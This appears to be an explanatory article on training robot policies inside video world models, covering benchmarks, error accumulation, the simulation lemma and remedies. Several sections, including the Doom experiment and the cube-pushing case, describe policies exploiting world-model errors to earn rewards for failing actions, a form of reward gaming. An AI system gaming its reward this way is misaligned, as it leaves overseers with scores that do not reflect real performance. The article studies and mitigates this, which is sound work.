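They also used Veo to rank changes in the scene by how much each one lowered their best policy's success rate. Veo correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would lower it the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The score was 0.06 and the correlation with real success rates was 0.86, though the correlation is imprecise because they tested so few kinds of change.

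WorldFailBench's results for ranking policies are much worse. Across five policies in RoboTwin, the average correlation between success in the world model and in the simulator ranged from −0.31 for DreamDojo to 0.60 for DW05. Repeated simulator runs correlated with each other at 0.94, so the policies did differ consistently, and the world models mostly failed to reproduce those differences. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each task, which is harder than ranking policies on their average over many tasks. Many of their tasks also required long sequences of grasps and placements, while Google's runs stopped after eight seconds. The studies used different models too, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

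How well a world model predicts a failure probably also depends on the kind of failure. When the Gemini policy had to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the Veo videos showed the robot reaching for a banana instead. In other generated scenes, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues recreated these last two scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. To reveal such errors, a world model mainly has to show where the arm goes, which the models in WorldOracle did best. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects remains difficult for Veo, and in one of its videos a new object appeared as the gripper touched another. A developer could therefore trust such a model more to show a robot reaching for the wrong thing than to show whether its grip will hold.

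## What happens when agents trained in generated worlds meet the real one

A policy trained in a world model with success bias can earn rewards for repeating actions that fail. Yet in several 2026 studies, robots did much better at real tasks after their policies were trained in generated video.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task involves a sequence of 100 contacts, and a world model shows the right result of each contact 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model gets the whole sequence right only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). With ten contacts, it gets the whole sequence right 90% of the time.

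A video model generates each chunk from the end of the previous one, so errors in one chunk can affect the next. *World-VLA-Loop*, which trains robot policies inside a video model, found that on long tasks the similarity between generated and true frames (1 means identical) fell from 0.74 at frame 200 to 0.63 at frame 300. The paper left out tasks that take 300 to 400 frames, because the video becomes too blurry to judge success reliably.

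A standard result, known as the simulation lemma, limits how far a policy's score in a model can be from its real score:

$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{model}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $J$ is the return of policy $\pi$, its expected total reward with each step's reward discounted by another factor of $\gamma$. Rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and follow the same rule in the model and in reality. The error $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the model's distribution of next states and the real one, averaged over the states and actions the policy encounters. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

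The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice because a longer task has more steps where the model can be wrong, and each error can affect more future reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the highest possible return is 100. A model error of 1% allows a gap of 99, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. An error of 0.01% allows a gap of about 1.

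This guarantee is for the worst case, in which any error makes the agent lose all its future reward. An error in predicting the weather outside the window counts as much as an error in predicting the grasp. Real robots can also recover, for example by trying again after a miss, so a model may still train a good policy even if its guarantee is useless.

The more practical problem is that $\varepsilon$ depends on the states the policy visits, and training changes those states. A small error on old recordings therefore doesn't guarantee a small error for the new policy.

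### How a policy exploits its world model

Training favours whatever scores well in the model, including behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. Suppose a developer tests 100 policies that each succeed 50% of the time on a real robot, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The policy with the highest estimate will score about 75% on average, but it will still succeed only 50% of the time on the robot. Choosing the highest score creates this overestimate even though the model has no overall bias, and reinforcement learning makes many such choices in sequence.

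False successes are also more dangerous than false failures. If a model wrongly shows a good reach failing, the policy loses one useful option. But the policy repeats a bad reach that the model wrongly shows succeeding, so the error becomes more common as training goes on.

*World-VLA-Loop* describes a real robot arm that had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy tended to move the gripper in front of the cube, which doesn't push it in. The world model had not learned what such movements really do, and the policy had earned rewards for them.

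Liu and colleagues show that a world model can make large errors outside its training data. In a simulated task, they moved a bowl beyond the range of positions in the recordings used to train the world model. One policy's true success rate fell from 68% to 0% over 25 trials at each set of positions, but its success rate inside the world model was still 36%. A policy in training could reach similarly unfamiliar situations through its own actions.

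Exploitation doesn't always get worse, though. Liu and colleagues also took the actions a policy chose inside their ordinary world model and replayed them in the simulator. Agreement between the model's rewards and the true outcomes, measured as an F1 score, rose from 63% before training to 80% after 50 rounds. If the policy had mainly been learning to exploit errors, agreement should have fallen. But this test covered only one task, and a better policy's attempts may simply be easier to judge.

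### The 2018 Doom experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported the founding experiment on this problem. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a scene from the video game *Doom*. Each attempt lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute, and the score is the number of steps the agent survives. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers recorded 10,000 attempts at the game by a player that moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict how likely each possible next compressed frame was and how likely the agent was to die. The researchers then trained a tiny controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside these predictions and moved it to the real game.

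A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks the next frame. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the scores from 100 attempts in the real game for an agent trained at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
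| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than a random player in the real game. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agents did, so the agents had nothing to dodge. Agents transferred best at 1.15, where the model was harder than the game. At 1.30, the model was so erratic that the agents learned less.

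In early runs, an agent also found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or made half-formed fireballs disappear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the experiment, describes an agent in this position as optimizing "against the quirks of a neural network". This controller had an unusual advantage because it received the model's internal memory as an input, while a robot policy that receives only generated frames has less information about the model to exploit.

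Low temperature and preference tuning both narrow a model's outcomes, but low temperature favors whichever outcome was already more likely, while tuning favors the one people like. In the usual definition, a temperature of $\tau$ raises the odds between two outcomes to the power $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, a grasp that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed in 98% of videos, and one that succeeds 40% of the time would succeed in 2%. The preference tuning in the earlier example multiplies the odds of success by 7.39, which raises the two success rates to 92% and 83%.

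In the *Doom* experiment, the world model left out the danger that the agent had to learn to avoid. If people dislike watching failed grasps, tuning a robot's world model on their preferences could similarly remove those failures. The experiment suggests that a policy trained in such a model would do worse on the real robot, but it doesn't test this, since Ha and Schmidhuber changed how they sampled from a small game model and used no human preferences.

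Narrowed outcomes can also slow learning. GRPO updates the policy using differences within a group of attempts, so a group whose attempts all have the same outcome provides no training signal. With groups of eight and a true success rate of 60%, fewer than 2% of groups have identical outcomes. If tuning raises the success rate in the generated world to 92%, about half of them do. Liu and colleagues discard such groups, so training with such a model would require about twice as many generated attempts for each useful one.

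A world model can also reproduce visual detail that the task doesn't need while missing detail that it does. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of their work, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) report that their compression network reproduced the brick patterns on the walls in *Doom* but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for the task in a racing game.

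### Copying generated videos

A policy that learns from generated videos copies what it sees instead of searching the world model for high scores, so it has less opportunity to exploit the model's errors. It still copies any errors in the videos.

*DreamGen*, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2025, is the best-known example. They adapted video generators to a robot, then trained its policy on the generated videos and the actions inferred from them. A humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours this way, although people had demonstrated only one pick-and-place task in one setting. A video generator can evidently supply movements missing from a robot's own recordings. The WorldArena results showed that the benefit of such data depends on the generator.

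A later method, VLAW, lets a policy act inside a world model and then trains it to imitate the attempts that appear to succeed. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WEVO*, tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid, with 20 real trials of each of three tasks:

- Walk to a table and put a bottle in a box.
- Pick up a bottle, turn, walk to a basket on the floor and put the bottle inside.
- Lift a basket with both hands and move it to a table.

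The original policy, trained on 200 simulated demonstrations per task, succeeded in 14 of 60 real trials (23.3%). After VLAW, it succeeded in 20 (33.3%), though the difference could be due to chance. A policy that imitates only apparent successes doesn't learn from failures, and if the world model shows a miss as a pick-up, the policy learns to copy the miss.

### Practising inside a video model

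Reinforcement learning has produced larger gains. The table gives average success on real robots for three 2026 studies. Each study adapted its world model to the tasks it tested.

| Study | Robot and tasks | Real trials per task | Before | After | Real recordings per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *World-VLA-Loop* | Franka arm, 2 tasks | 30 | 20.0% | 51.7% | 80–100, plus new runs |
| Liu and colleagues | AgileX two-armed robot, 4 tasks | 50 | 31.0% | 51.0% | 90 |
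| Chen and colleagues | Unitree G1 humanoid, 3 tasks | 20 | 23.3% | 75.0% | 20 |

The tasks in *World-VLA-Loop* were placing a cup on a plate and pushing the cube into the dustpan. Its world model predicts the reward along with the video. A small added network, the reward head, reads the generator's internal features and predicts whether the robot has succeeded. In simplified notation, training minimises

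$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} + \lambda\sum_t (\hat r_t - r_t)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ is the usual prediction loss, $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $r_t$ is the recorded one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Training the reward head and the video generator together also improved the videos. On real-robot recordings, 90% of generated videos showed the true outcome, compared with 80% without the reward head and 54% when the training data left out near-successes. The reward head's classifications were correct 94% of the time, compared with 84% for a general vision-language model. But the reward head can share the generator's mistakes because it uses the generator's features as input. In the first round, it evidently rewarded the policy for moving in front of the cube.

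For the second round, the researchers ran the improved policy on the real robot, added its successes and near-successes to the data, and retrained the world model. They then restarted training from the original policy, so longer training can't explain the further gain.

| Task | Original policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push the cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

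Across both tasks, successes rose from 12 to 23 and then to 31 out of 60. The overall gain is clear, but chance alone could explain the rise from 23 to 31.

Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the world model. They trained the same policy in two versions of a model and tested it on righting a bottle, grasping a pen, stacking cups and inserting a test tube. Both versions used the same 80 real attempts per task, including failures. One had only ordinary training. The other also had to match the recorded outcomes, using a loss that in simplified form is

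$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat z, c)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}.$$

Here $\hat z$ is V-JEPA 2's description of a generated attempt, and $c$ contains the starting frame, the instruction and the actions. $D$ is a critic, a network that learns to score real recordings above generated attempts under the same $c$. Training the world model to raise the critic's score pushes it towards what really happened after those actions. The method resembles tuning with a reward model, except that it uses recordings as the standard instead of votes.

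The original policy succeeded in 62 of 200 real trials. Training in the ordinary model raised this to 78, which could be luck, and training in the aligned model raised it to 102. The difference between the two trained policies is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.016$). The aligned model had received extra training, but a comparison in simulation suggests that this doesn't fully explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues left out the critic but kept the other training, the resulting policies did worse on both tasks tested, by 14 and 24 percentage points.

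The alignment also improved the videos visually, along with their physics. They looked more like the recordings from the robot's cameras, but nobody asked whether people liked them more.

In Chen and colleagues' system, a physics engine calculates how the robot's body moves, and the video model generates what its camera would see, including the objects. A separate network estimates how much of the task is complete, and increases in that estimate serve as rewards. Training used 480 generated attempts per task.

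They also applied the same learning method to two alternatives:

| Training after the original policy | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| In a conventional simulator | 10.0% |
| On the 20 real recordings per task | 48.3% |
| In the video model | 75.0% |

The third row shows that the video model got more out of the same 20 recordings, with help from 11 hours of simulated play and the simulated demonstrations. It doesn't show that generated practice beats real practice, because the comparison policy learned from fixed recordings and couldn't try anything new on the robot. In *World-VLA-Loop*, the original policy had already trained on about 50 of the successful recordings used for the world model. Liu and colleagues gave their world model 80 recordings per task that the original policy hadn't trained on, and they don't report a policy trained directly on those recordings,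 so some of their gain over the original policy may come from the extra data and not from practice in video.

A physics engine may not be enough to solve the problem. The conventional simulator calculates contacts properly and uses a photorealistic reconstruction of the room, yet training in it made the policy worse. Chen and colleagues think the policy exploited remaining differences between the simulator's images and the robot's camera images. If they are right, the appearance of a simulated world matters a great deal for training an agent, but only in how closely it matches the agent's camera images.

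Two other papers support the same conclusion. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compared versions of a world model on simulated object-handling tasks. Practice in the least accurate version raised the policy's success rate by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 13.8 points for a better version and 33.4 points for the best, which was fine-tuned on about 500 recordings.

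None of the three studies in the first table describes tuning its world model on human preferences. All three started from models in NVIDIA's Cosmos family. Earlier training may have shaped those models toward human preferences, and the studies' own training on robot recordings may have removed that influence. The results show that practice in generated video can help a real robot even if the world model isn't tuned for appeal, but they don't show how such tuning would have affected the outcome.

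### NVIDIA's interactive models

NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) reports tests of the Cosmos 3 models released that November, but gives less evidence about transfer to real robots than its subject might suggest.

Sim-Bimanual predicts video from robot commands. Given the recorded actions from 332 clips of 30 seconds each, it generated frames that were closer to the recordings than DreamDojo's were. But no policy reacted to the generated video, and NVIDIA notes that contact, task success and behaviour with a live policy need separate tests.

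NVIDIA tested Sim-Transfer with a live policy controlling a simulated G1 robot, which had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. The policy had learned from 402 real demonstrations. A conventional simulator calculated the physics, and Sim-Transfer turned the simulator's depth maps into camera images for the policy. From 32 starting positions, the policy succeeded 27 times with the generated images and 22 times with the simulator's own images.

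That result makes the generated images look more helpful than they were, because NVIDIA had adjusted the description of the scene using the same starting positions and the same version of the policy. It also tested five versions of the policy from other points in its training. Across all six versions, the policy succeeded in 117 of 192 attempts with generated images and 114 with ordinary ones, so the generated images made almost no difference.

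This test reverses the others by putting a policy trained on real recordings into a simulated world. It shows that such a policy can work with generated images, but not that practising with them would improve its performance on a real robot. NVIDIA trained both models without preference tuning, first to predict recorded video and then to imitate slower versions of themselves in fewer steps.

### Comparing the remedies

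**Shorter rollouts** give errors less time to build up. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a ten-step rollout that starts from a real frame has about a 90% chance of containing no errors. Most tasks take more than ten steps, so the policy needs some reward before the task is complete. Progress rewards like those Chen and colleagues used could provide it. Their policy succeeded in 75.0% of real trials when trained with progress rewards, and in 45.0% when only final success was rewarded. Their rollouts lasted up to a minute, so this result supports progress rewards but not short rollouts.

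Liu and colleagues instead trained their world model to handle longer rollouts by making it continue from its own generated frames over four chunks. Training over eight chunks had no clear further benefit.

**Penalties for uncertainty** discourage a policy from going where the model is unreliable. They have a firm basis in theory. Let $e(s,a)$ be the model's error for a given state and action, measured as in the simulation lemma. Then

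$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\sum_t \gamma^t\Big[r(s_t,a_t) - \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,e(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A policy that scores well after the penalty is therefore guaranteed to do at least that well in reality. But nobody knows $e$, and the penalty needed for this guarantee is severe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1% error cancels almost the whole reward for a step. A smaller penalty is more practical but loses the guarantee.

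A developer can estimate the unknown error by training an ensemble of several world models and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This catches errors that differ from model to model, but not errors the models share. Suppose five models all learned from successful demonstrations, or were all tuned on the same votes, and they show a grasp succeeding 90% to 94% of the time when it really succeeds 60% of the time. Their close agreement would make the false successes look trustworthy. Running several large video models would also multiply the compute needed for every rollout.

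Chen and colleagues use a less compute-intensive kind of ensemble, made of 20 critics that estimate future reward. Training relies on the lowest of the 20 estimates, which guards against overestimating an action's value. But all the critics learn from the same generated videos, so they can't detect false pick-ups in them. Chen and colleagues didn't test the system without the ensemble, so its contribution to the result is unknown.

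Fresh data can mean new generated attempts or new real ones. New generated attempts keep the training data matched to the policy as it changes. When Chen and colleagues generated all 480 attempts with the original policy, final success was 58.3%, compared with 75.0% when they generated new attempts in each round. But new generated attempts still contain the errors of the model that produced them.

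If the world model, its reward head and every member of an ensemble share an error, only new real attempts can reveal it. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber had already proposed running the agent in the real environment, retraining the world model on what happens, training the agent again, and repeating the process. In *World-VLA-Loop*, the world model learned from new recordings what happens when the gripper moves in front of the cube, and the next policy pushed more precisely.

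A small number of real trials is enough to detect a large error of this kind. If a policy succeeds 92% of the time in a world model but only 60% of the time in the real world, 20 real attempts will include at least five failures about 95% of the time, compared with about 2% if the real success rate were also 92%.
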